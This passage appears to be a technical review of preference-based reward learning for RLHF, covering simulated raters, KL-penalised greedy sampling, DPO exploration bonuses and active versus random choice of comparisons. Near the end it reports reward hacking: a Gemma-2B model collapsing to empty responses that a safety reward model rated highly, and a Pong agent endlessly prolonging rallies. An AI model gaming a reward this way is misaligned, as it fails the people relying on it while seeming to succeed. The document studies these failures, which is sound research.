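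The simulated rater also makes only the kind of errors that the learning program assumes, because both use the Bradley-Terry model, in which mistakes are common only when two runs are about equally good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier labels in the garden. Increasing the noise setting by 10 per cent made no difference, but doubling it made the agent worse. Doubling lowers the rater's accuracy on a pair from 90 per cent to 75 per cent, for example. In the insulin task, the labels may contain hardly any noise. If rewards there are on the scale of Laidlaw and colleagues' figures, the baseline loses about 13 points per step, and a run just 1 per cent better would win practically every comparison.

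Long runs are also a problem because each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before in the simulated rater's judgement. The program cuts insulin runs into segments of 1,920 steps to save memory, so the first 460 steps of a segment carry about 99 per cent of the weight. A doctor reviewing the same record would be unlikely to ignore the remaining three-quarters.

Cao and colleagues ran a small test of their method in which five volunteers made 400 comparisons in a window-opening task. The robot learned faster and more reliably than one that started from scratch. Although the volunteers could see each clip's true return on the screen, in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-return clip looked clumsy or indirect.

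Repeated rounds would also delay real raters, who would have to wait for a new agent to train before each batch. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, try to remove the rounds in pandemic, insulin and driving tasks. A language model proposes a few measurable features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. Their program then generates combinations of these features for a rater to compare, without running any agent.

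The resulting rewards ranked real runs at least as accurately as rewards learned from preferences over real runs. This approach also lets a rater judge outcomes that neither the baseline nor the current policy would produce. However, some of these outcomes may be impossible in practice, and the rater would miss any flaw outside the chosen features. The labels came from the true reward or a language model, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge invented outcomes.

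## Why can language-model training need less exploration?

A language model trained with a KL penalty never entirely stops giving a response that its baseline gives. Raters therefore keep seeing some responses that the learned reward underrates, and their labels can correct errors that would trap a greedy learner in an ordinary bandit problem. Raters see these responses more often when the penalty is stronger. A greedy learner provably does well under a strong penalty, partly because the penalty lowers the standard it has to meet. Under a weak penalty, the learner may need an impractical number of rounds to do well.

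### What the penalty does to the best policy

Training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average reward of π − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the baseline. The KL term is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over the responses a that the model gives to prompts x. It is zero when the model behaves exactly like the baseline and grows as the two diverge. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Many papers write β for 1/η.

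The policy that maximises J has a simple form:

π\*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(η · R(x, a)) / Z(x).

The best penalised policy multiplies each response's baseline probability by a factor that grows with its reward R, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the baseline gives a bad answer (reward 0) nine times in ten and a good answer (reward 1) otherwise. With η = 2, the good answer's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the bad answer's is 0.9, so the best penalised policy gives the good answer about 45 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the good answer.

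*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on a consequence of this formula. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(ηR) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does Z, which is an average of such factors. The ratio π\*(a|x)/π₀(a|x) is therefore between exp(−η) and exp(η) for every reward function in that range, including badly wrong ones. If the learned reward had the two answers the wrong way round, the model would still give the good answer 1.5 per cent of the time.

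An ordinary greedy learner stops giving a response that its reward function wrongly rates as poor, so it never gets the feedback that would correct the error. With a penalty for departing from the baseline model, the learner still sometimes gives every response that the baseline gives. It therefore collects comparisons that contradict a wrong reward function, unless the function is wrong only about responses that the baseline never gives.

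### Greedy sampling with a guarantee

Wu and colleagues' algorithm starts with the baseline as its current policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the baseline.
2. Ask a rater which response is better.
3. Find the reward function, among a fixed set of candidates, that makes all the labels so far most probable.
4. Make the best penalised policy for that reward function the new current policy.

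This resembles the repair loop of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. Step 4 adds no bonus for uncertainty, so the algorithm is greedy. Its responses are random only because of the penalty.

For raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the proof shows that total regret over T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

4η · exp(2η + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

N is the number of candidate reward functions, and d, the eluder dimension, limits how often a new comparison can be surprising given the earlier ones. In the theorem, exp(η) is shorthand for the exponential part and O(log T) is shorthand for the growth over time.

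The proof has three main parts. First, a small error in the reward shifts the penalised policy only slightly, and because the objective is smooth, a slight shift away from its maximum loses very little. The loss in a round is at most η times the average *squared* error in the reward. In an ordinary bandit, a small error can change which action is chosen. Second, the average has to be over responses that matter to the policy, while the data come from the responses the learner has drawn. The ratio bound relates the errors on these two sets of responses, up to a factor of exp(2η). Third, the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/t after t rounds, so the losses again add up to about log T. Comparisons can't determine the reward's overall level, but this does no harm because a constant added to every response's reward cancels when the formula divides by Z.

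By the same reasoning, the learner may not even need fresh responses. Wu and colleagues prove that greedy fitting also works on a fixed dataset. If both responses in every pair come from the baseline, about 6η · exp(2η + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε comparisons are enough to get within ε of the penalised optimum.

These guarantees require the true reward function to be among the candidates. If raters care about whether an answer is true but no candidate reward depends on truth, the learned reward won't depend on it either, however many rounds of labels are collected. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for raters whose preferences don't come from any reward function, such as those who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their result still requires the true preference model to be among the candidates, and the constant in the proof grows as fast as exp(9η).

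Their simulations were small, with six possible responses per prompt, rewards linear in known features, and five runs of each method. With η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than versions with an optimism bonus, but its regret grew similarly over time. It also converged with η = 2 and η = 3. Even at η = 3, the factor exp(η) is only about 20, so a greedy learner probably had little to miss in these tests.

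The exponential factor matters much more for weaker penalties. The constant 4η · exp(2η + 1) is about 1,200 at η = 2 and 50 billion at η = 10. The learner can lose at most 2 per round in this setting, so at η = 10 the bound is uninformative until after tens of billions of rounds. Standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to η between 10 and 100. In practice, rewards may also span a range wider than 1, in which case the exponent grows in proportion to the range.

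### Regret against a penalised optimum

The regret in these theorems is the shortfall from the best *penalised* policy, which can be far worse than the best possible behaviour. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the baseline gives the rewarded response one time in a million. The table shows what the formula implies for several penalties, and its last column gives the regret per round of a learner that always follows the baseline.

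| η | Largest factor, exp(η) | How often the penalised optimum gives the good response | Regret per round of staying at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.0007% | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 55% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.31 |

At η = 10, no candidate policy can give the good response more than about 2.2 per cent of the time. A learner that reaches the optimum has zero regret but an average reward of only 0.02 out of a possible 1. A learner that never discovers the good response also has almost no regret. Exploration is unnecessary here mostly because finding the good response would barely improve the objective.

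At η = 20, the optimal policy gives the good response nearly every time, but a greedy learner still at the baseline draws that response only by chance, which takes about half a million rounds at two draws per round. The optimal policy switches from rarely giving the good response to usually giving it when η times the reward advantage reaches the logarithm of one over the response's baseline probability, which is about 14 in this example.

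The penalised optimum does meet the lowest standard for a corrected objective, because its true reward can't be lower than the baseline's. The baseline has no penalty, and the optimum scores at least as well as the baseline even after its own penalty is subtracted. Whether its true reward is also near-optimal depends on how often the baseline already gives good responses.

A reward function learned under a strong penalty may also be unsafe to reuse under a weaker one. Suppose the one-in-a-million response is worthless, but the learned reward rates it at 1. At η = 10, the model gives that response about once in fifty answers. A new model trained on the same reward at η = 20 gives it almost every time.

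### The argument for exploring on purpose

*Greedy* training for language models had a well-known counterexample before Wu and colleagues published their theorem. It comes from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* and concerns *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, a popular method that needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the penalised optimum in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the difference in reward between two responses a and b must be

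β · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β · log(π(b)/π₀(b)).

The program can therefore put this difference into the Bradley-Terry model and fit the policy directly to the labels. In *online DPO*, it draws both responses from the current policy, gets a label, refits and repeats.

The counterexample has just two responses. Response a has a reward of 1, response b has a reward of 1/2, and the baseline gives a with probability exp(−1/(8β)). There are two candidate policies, the baseline and the penalised optimum. As long as both draws are b, the rater compares b with itself, so both candidates fit the labels equally well and the program may simply keep the baseline. With constant probability this continues for

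T = ½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds, and in all of them the policy falls short of the penalised optimum by at least 1/8. For β = 0.01, the baseline gives response a about once in 268,000 draws, and the learner can stay at the baseline for 134,000 rounds. For β = 0.02, it is only about 260 rounds.

The proposed remedy adds one term to the DPO loss. The program draws one response from the current policy and one from the baseline, and then chooses the policy that minimises

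α · Σ log π(baseline response) − Σ log σ(β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l))).

The first sum runs over all the baseline responses drawn so far. The second is the usual DPO loss over all labelled pairs, where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one and σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The weight α sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimises the total, so the first term favours policies that give the baseline's responses less often, provided they still fit the labels. This is a form of optimism, because a policy gives those responses less often only if the reward it implies is higher for other responses.

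In the counterexample, the bonus works after a single round. The labels can't separate the two candidates, but when β = 0.01, log π(b) is almost 0 under the baseline and about −37.5 under the optimum. The program therefore picks the optimum, which almost always gives response *a*, so the rater sees that response. With many candidates, the bonus would also make the learner try rare responses that turn out to be bad, and each of those would use up labels.

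The guarantee for this method depends on *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible single distribution of responses would cover what every candidate policy does. In the counterexample a fair coin would do, so coverability is at most 2, however rarely the baseline gives response a. Ignoring logarithms, the shortfall after T rounds is about

(V + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(coverability/T),

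where R_max is the range of the rewards and V limits how far a candidate policy can move from the baseline. The factor exp(1/β) has disappeared, though an exponential in the reward range remains. The guarantee also assumes that the program finds the policy that minimises the loss. That is a hard optimisation problem, and the researchers expect it to get harder as β shrinks.

In preliminary experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with and without the bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, the trained model scored 29.4 with the bonus and 27.3 without it. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Separate training runs can differ by 3 or 4 points, so these gaps may be noise. The experiments also departed from the theory, since both responses came from the current policy and the bonus was zero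 in the last round. With β = 0.1, the penalty was too strong for the counterexample to apply, at least if rewards have a range of about 1.

### Why the two results don't conflict

With β = 0.01, η is 100. The learner in the counterexample loses at least 1/8 in each of 134,000 rounds, or about 17,000 in total. Wu and colleagues' bound at η = 100 contains the factor exp(201), which is about 10⁸⁷, so it allows this loss and far larger ones. The greedy learner's regret eventually grows only with log T, but that may not happen until after any realistic training run would have ended.

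Switching from online DPO to Wu and colleagues' algorithm wouldn't avoid the problem. Suppose the candidates are the true reward function and one that rates both responses at 1/2. The second makes the baseline optimal, and while the learner follows the baseline, both of its draws come from the same distribution as before. If the program breaks ties in favour of the baseline, the delay is just as long.

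Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is unavoidable or only a product of their proof. For a greedy learner that breaks ties this way, some exponential factor is unavoidable, since the loss in the counterexample grows at least as fast as exp(η/8). The gap between exp(η/8) and exp(2η) is still very wide, so typical performance could be much better than the bound.

### Fresh responses and fixed datasets

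Neither argument accounts for how greedy learning can make later labels more informative. Once a rare good response has turned up a few times, refitting makes it more common, so the next batch of labels reveals more. Suppose the baseline gives a good answer once in 1,000 times. Among 10,000 pairs of its responses, about 20 contain one good and one bad answer, and only those pairs show which is better. If the refitted policy gives the good answer 20 per cent of the time, the next 10,000 pairs contain about 3,200 such comparisons, rather than the 20 that another 10,000 pairs from the baseline would add.

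Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a version of this observation for online DPO with large batches and no exploration bonus. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that the candidate policies' log-probabilities are linear in those features. Their coverage number C measures how much more the features vary under the penalised optimum than under the policy that supplies the data, in the direction where this difference is largest. When C is high, the data contain little information about some combination of features that matters for the optimum.

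With a fixed dataset from the baseline, the worst-case number of labels needed for an error of ε is at least about C/ε². With fresh responses in each round, it is about

(R²/ε²) or C · log(R/ε), whichever is larger,

where R limits how far the policies can be from one another. Coverage multiplies the cost of precision for a fixed dataset, but for fresh responses it is more like an entry fee. If C is a million, R is 10 and ε is 0.01, then, ignoring constants, the fixed dataset needs 10 billion labels and fresh sampling needs about 7 million.

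The first batch still comes from the baseline and must contain about C comparisons, or the policy may not improve at all. In the worst case C is exponential in R, so sampling from the current policy makes good behaviour common quickly only after the baseline has produced it.

Kim and colleagues also show how deliberate exploration, planned before training and never updated, could keep the number of labels from depending on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads responses evenly over the feature space. Two rounds are then enough. The distribution has to be computed from known features and cover every prompt, so it isn't obvious how to do this for a large language model.

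In their experiments, fresh responses helped without any exploration. On a summarisation task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model improved over five rounds of online DPO, while a model trained five times on the first round's data stopped improving early and then got worse. The online model also received five times as many labels, which may explain part of the difference. On general chat, three passes over fixed data raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 41.3, while three rounds of fresh responses instead raised it to 45.4.

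The ratio bound protects a greedy learner only if the baseline stays fixed. Some methods instead penalise distance from the *previous round's* policy. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(ηR) again, so after K rounds the largest possible factor is exp(Kη). Five rounds at η = 2 have the same effect as one at η = 10, and with enough rounds the model gives only the highest-rated response. Kim and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in one such method, REBEL, whose score fell from 43.8 after three rounds to 42.9 after five. A version that corrected for the accumulated shift kept improving, to 44.1.

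### When the baseline always loses

The factor exp(2R_max) in the guarantee for the exploration bonus comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve, not from rare responses. At those ends, comparisons with a poor baseline hardly distinguish between good policies, such as the earlier ones that scored 5 and 8 points above it. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even the worst response beats the best one 27 per cent of the time.

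*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* removes this exponential factor by repeatedly replacing the comparison policy with the policy learned so far. Training starts with the baseline as the comparison policy. The replacement happens after a fixed number of rounds, and this repeats about R_max times. Each stage gains at least a constant amount of reward, because a policy that nearly always wins must be clearly better than the one it beats. By the last stage, the comparison policy is good enough that differences in reward show up in the labels.

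The exploration bonus also changes, favouring reward functions under which the best policy would win most often against the comparison policy, rather than those under which it would earn the highest reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that takes this approach and measures regret in preference probabilities to avoid the exponential factor.

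The number of labels in the resulting guarantee grows with the seventh power of R_max, while the earlier guarantee implies growth of about exp(4R_max). For a reward range of 10, ignoring all other factors, these terms are 10 million and about 2 × 10¹⁷. The new guarantee also has no exponential dependence on 1/β, though it assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features and that the best policy isn't too far from the baseline.

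The measured gains are much smaller. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on held-out prompts was 72.4 per cent for online DPO without a bonus, 73.0 per cent with the earlier bonus and 73.3 per cent with the new method. The corresponding AlpacaEval scores were 36.1, 38.2 and 40.1. The researchers used a simplified bonus to save computation, and they think it encourages longer answers. Either these prompts have few good responses that the starting model almost never gives, or the bonuses don't find them.

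The same paper tests the choice of comparison policy using online DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the model beat the original baseline 91.2 per cent of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4 per cent when one came from the baseline. The researchers report that average reward levelled off with baseline pairs and kept rising otherwise, although their table shows a higher third-round average for baseline pairs. They conclude that baseline comparisons trained the model to beat the baseline reliably, but then provided little further useful feedback.

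*Exploratory Preference Optimization* notes that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when the penalty is weak, even if the baseline covers good responses well, because two draws from a narrow policy are often nearly the same. A comparison policy that starts as the baseline and improves in stages avoids both problems, since it differs from the current policy without always losing to it.

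## Does choosing which comparisons to label beat choosing at random?

Choosing which comparisons to label sometimes beats choosing at random, but the gains are unreliable. They are clearest when labels are few and the program trains only a small reward model on top of a fixed language model. When the language model itself learns from the labels and writes fresh responses each round, random choice often does just as well. In both cases, the comparisons come from a *pool* of behaviours that some policy has already produced, so raters can't see a flaw that doesn't appear in the pool.

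### What each rule looks for

Suppose a program has fitted a reward function to the labels so far and can request only one more. For each unlabelled pair, it estimates how much better one behaviour is than the other, with a margin of error. A different rule for choosing the next pair would select each of these four invented pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap in reward | Margin of error | Rule that picks it |
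|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | ±0.5 | Reward margin |
| B | 3.0 | ±2.0 | Optimal experimental design |
| C | 0.2 | ±0.4 | Uncertainty sampling |
| D | 0.5 | ±1.5 | Ensemble disagreement |

The *reward margin* rule picks pair A, where the estimated gap is largest. If the rater disagrees with such a confident prediction, the label leads to a large correction.

*Uncertainty sampling* does the opposite and picks pair C, where the predicted preference is closest to 50 per cent. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that a prediction can be near 50 per cent either because the program lacks data, which another label would help to fix, or because raters disagree, in which case another label reveals little.

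*Ensemble disagreement* tries to separate these two cases by comparing the predictions of several reward models. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) defines a pair's score as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favour the first behaviour. The score is 0 when the models agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. Pair D would probably score highest, because its gap is the smallest relative to its error. A related rule, *information gain*, estimates how much the rater's answer would reveal about the reward function.

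*Optimal experimental design* chooses pairs based on the error and ignores the size of the gap. It describes each pair by a list of features and selects the pairs whose labels would best determine the features' weights. D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights, while G-optimal design reduces the largest error in any prediction. A simple version of the G-optimal rule picks pair B, which has the widest margin of error.

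The program uses *entropy*, a measure of how unsure a language model is about what to write, to choose prompts. It samples several responses to a prompt and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. A high average means the model could write many different things, but it doesn't directly show which of them people prefer. The average also tends to be higher for long responses, because each extra word lowers a response's probability.

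*Thompson sampling* draws one reward function at random from those still plausible and picks the response with the highest reward under that function. *Double Thompson sampling* does this twice to get a pair of responses to compare. Both responses then have some chance of being the best, so the program doesn't use labels to rank responses already known to be poor.

In the experiments below, all these rules choose among existing samples. They can still affect later behaviour indirectly, because the labels change the model that generates the next pool of samples. Thompson sampling would become deliberate exploration if the program trained an agent on the randomly drawn reward function, because the agent would then seek out whatever that function rewards.

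### Early tests on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues applied the disagreement rule with three reward models, choosing from ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. To test the rule, they repeated their experiments with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels per run on robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari games. According to Gleave and Irving, choosing by disagreement made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks. In some tasks it did worse than random choice. Christiano and colleagues describe their rule as a crude approximation to choosing the most valuable query.

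Later results were also mixed. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing comparisons by disagreement helped a simulated robot arm learn some tasks, especially opening a drawer, but made no difference in others. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. But random sampling recovered most of the achievable return, and the amount of behaviour in each comparison mattered more than which comparisons the program chose.

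*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested how the benefit depends on the number of labels. The program started with 25, 50 or 100 random labels on recorded runs of a simulated robot and then chose further pairs by disagreement between models. This beat random choice in all three cases, by the most with 50. The likely reason is that 25 labels are too few to train models whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without selection. If so, selection is most useful in the middle of learning, and an experiment with far more or fewer labels could easily miss the benefit.

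### Early tests on language models

Gleave and Irving tested uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and a form of Thompson sampling on a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, their program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They trained a 417-million-parameter model five times with each method. None of the methods produced significantly more accurate models than random choice did.

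To find out why, they trained an ensemble on labels from another model, so that they knew the correct preference probabilities and could measure the ensemble's errors. The correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with 3 models and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. All the models started from the same pretrained language model, with only the final layer set at random, and Gleave and Irving suspect that this left them too alike, so that they tended to make the same mistakes.

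Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, had more success with the reward margin. They used DPO, in which the margin is calculated from the probabilities that the model and its baseline give to the two responses. In each round, the current model wrote pairs of responses to 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 pairs that the selection rule ranked highest. A combined rule first chose prompts by entropy and then pairs by margin. The table shows average win rates over nine runs, with standard errors of about one point or less. To determine these rates, GPT-4 compared the film reviews with the untrained model's and the summaries with human-written ones.

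| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The margin rule's lead on film reviews shrank from 6 points to 2 as labels accumulated. With only the first 128 labels, there was no clear difference between the rules. The margin rule can't rank comparisons when choosing those first labels, because the model is still identical to its baseline and every response has an implicit reward of zero.

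Muldrew and colleagues argue that the rule works by finding pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly, and their data did contain many such pairs. DPO scales each update by the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer. If the model is 95 per cent confident, a label that contradicts it gets a weight of 0.95 and a label that confirms it gets 0.05. The average weight exceeds 0.5, the weight for a pair the model considers evenly balanced, only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time. Large corrections are therefore probably not the whole explanation. Pairs with a large margin may also contain responses that differ more in quality, which would make their labels more reliable.

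*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reports the largest gain. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the program chose two for comparison. A much larger model simulated the rater. The program left Gemini Nano unchanged and trained only small networks that took its internal representation of each response as input. Ten such networks formed the ensemble. To test the learned reward, the program used it to pick the highest-scoring of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the simulated rater compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

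With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling performed as well as random pairs did with 30,000. A rule that picked the pair with the most uncertain preference did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept requesting labels for poor responses whose exact ranking didn't matter.

### A direct test with newer models

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, gave random and active selection the same number of labels in online DPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from datasets on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples from each. Active selection followed Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which chooses prompts by entropy and then pairs by reward margin.

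The judges varied widely in quality. DeBERTa is a weak older reward model, Skywork a strong newer one, and Beaver a reward model for safety. In other runs, versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge rated each trained model's responses above those of its starting version, and how the model's average score changed on seven standard benchmarks of general ability. They ran every combination three times.

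Active selection had the higher average win rate in 10 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, and random selection did in the other 17. Many of the differences are within the noise, but some are too large to dismiss. The table shows six of the combinations.

| Dataset | Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
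| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

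In the first row, random selection leads by almost 19 points, and the win rates varied by only about one point between runs. With GPT-5 as the judge, the actively trained Qwen2.5-7B did no better than the model it started from. On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini, active selection gave better benchmark scores for all three models but lower win rates. This may be because the active labels changed the models less.

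The main exception is Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With Beaver or DeBERTa as the judge, random selection led to large average losses on the benchmarks, while active selection left general ability almost intact. The losses came from runs in which the model collapsed. In one Beaver run, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70 per cent. An empty response contains nothing harmful, which may be why a safety reward model rated it highly.

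Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile training steadier. Over all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six cases with random selection and three with active selection. This evidence is weak, because with three runs, a single collapse can produce an average loss of almost 10 points. Active selection also didn't prevent collapse on the instruction data, where Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with DeBERTa as the judge, and Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost similar amounts with Skywork.

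Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. In these experiments, the extra computation didn't reliably save any labels. If it did, it could be worthwhile when people supply the labels. Gleave and Irving assume that a careful comparison of two summaries takes five minutes, so avoiding even one such comparison per cycle would save more of a person's time than the selection takes on the computer.

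Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one active rule, no model above 7 billion parameters, and no data on programming or long reasoning. They think selection may help even less in much larger models, which have already learned more before preference training, but they leave this question open. They also caution that the results depend on the judge, and they used no human raters.

### Two positive results

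Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, base their rule on the model's gradients, which show how each weight in the network would have to change to raise a response's reward. For a prompt x with responses y₁ and y₂, let

g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂).

The rule picks the pair with the largest value of √(gᵀV⁻¹g), where g is the pair's gradient difference and the matrix V summarises the gradient differences of the pairs already chosen. If earlier labels have changed the network in much the same direction, V is large in that direction and the score is low. The rule therefore favours pairs that would change the network in a different direction. This is a form of optimal design for a whole neural network. To make the computation feasible, the program uses gradients for a small set of added weights and compresses them to 8,192 numbers. It also rescales the gradients to the same norm, because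 otherwise the length of a response would affect the score.

Lin and colleagues tested the gradient rule on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, with prompts that asked for summaries or long answers to questions. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The program then chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs to label. A reward model trained on human preferences both supplied the labels and scored the final responses. The gradient rule generally produced higher scores than random choice and two other active methods. One of those methods didn't get fresh responses from the improved model, so that comparison also reflects a different pool of pairs.

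Lin and colleagues also tested Muldrew and colleagues' method, which worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random choice on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that predictions with large margins are often wrong early in training, so labels correct them, but are mostly right later, when labels add little. This supports Oh and colleagues' finding that a rule based on reward margins is unreliable. Oh and colleagues didn't test the gradient rule, so their result doesn't contradict the success of *ActiveDPO*.

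Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard optimal design wastes labels on pairs whose ranking is already clear. In the invented example, pair B has the widest error, but its gap is almost certainly between 1 and 5, so the program already knows which behaviour is better. Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|.

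This is −1.0 for pair B, 0.2 for pair C and 1.0 for pair D, so the algorithm picks D.

The saving can be large in theory. Suppose there are d pairs, and labeling one gives no information about the others. All have a true gap of 1 except one, which has a much smaller gap, ε. A G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them to rank every pair correctly. Zhao and Jun's algorithm needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

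The algorithm was tested on human comparisons of chatbot responses, with 50 labels added at a time and results averaged over 50 runs. The language model, a small version of Gemma 2, stayed fixed, and only a linear reward on top of it was learned. The reward learned from the algorithm's choices predicted held-out preferences more accurately than rewards learned from random choices or from four other selection rules. It also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

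Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves a language model trained on it. They aim to rank every pair correctly, including near-ties, but an agent loses little by confusing two almost equally good responses. A rule for choosing comparisons that suits their goal may therefore use labels on distinctions that matter little for behaviour.

### Why the results differ

Whether choosing comparisons beats random selection depends partly on which model generates the random pairs. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, they always came from the original Gemini Nano. Only about 2 per cent of such pairs include a response from the top 1 per cent, yet in the final test the reward model had to find the best of 100. Double Thompson sampling concentrated on the responses that mattered for this test. In online DPO, the language model itself improves, so random pairs shift towards better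 responses without any selection rule. Oh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the current model's responses already make a good training set.

A rule based on uncertainty also needs good estimates of uncertainty. For a linear reward on fixed features, a formula gives a reasonable margin of error if the features are adequate. No equally reliable formula exists when the whole language model is trained, and Gleave and Irving's ensemble was a poor substitute. The gradient rule shows that selection can still help in that case, but its theoretical guarantee is for a simpler kind of network.

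The number of labels also matters. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, and Lin and colleagues added 50 per round, while the settings in Oh and colleagues' experiments imply 10,000 or more. With that many labels, random choice may cover most of the comparisons a selection rule would have picked. But Gleave and Irving found no benefit with about 1,000 labels either, so having few labels isn't enough by itself to make a selection rule better than random choice.

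The effect of noise in the labels is less predictable. Lin and colleagues expect all selection methods to perform similarly on very noisy data. But in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, selection helped a great deal even though the simulated rater gave the same answer twice to the same question only about 62 per cent of the time. Noise may do the most harm when a selection rule treats it as missing knowledge and keeps choosing pairs on which raters are divided. With human raters, the rule can also create noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative comparisons may be hard for people to answer, such as one between a very bad run and an irrelevant one.

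A selection rule may clearly beat random choice for reasons that have little to do with what it is meant to measure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a test of disagreement between AI judges and notes that prompts with high disagreement may also have longer responses or be harder. The design therefore compares the chosen prompts with both random prompts and prompts matched on such features. A pilot included only the random comparison, as do most of the experiments described here.

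### What a tie with random choice leaves open

When random choice matches an active rule, the two have made about equally good use of the same pool, which may still lack examples of the flaws that matter. Gleave and Irving say of their own negative result that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative than any in their dataset.

An experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows how much harm a poor pool of clips can do. They collected all the labels at the start of training, when the agent behaved almost randomly, instead of throughout. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips contained no such rallies, so raters could not have seen the problem whichever clips they were given.

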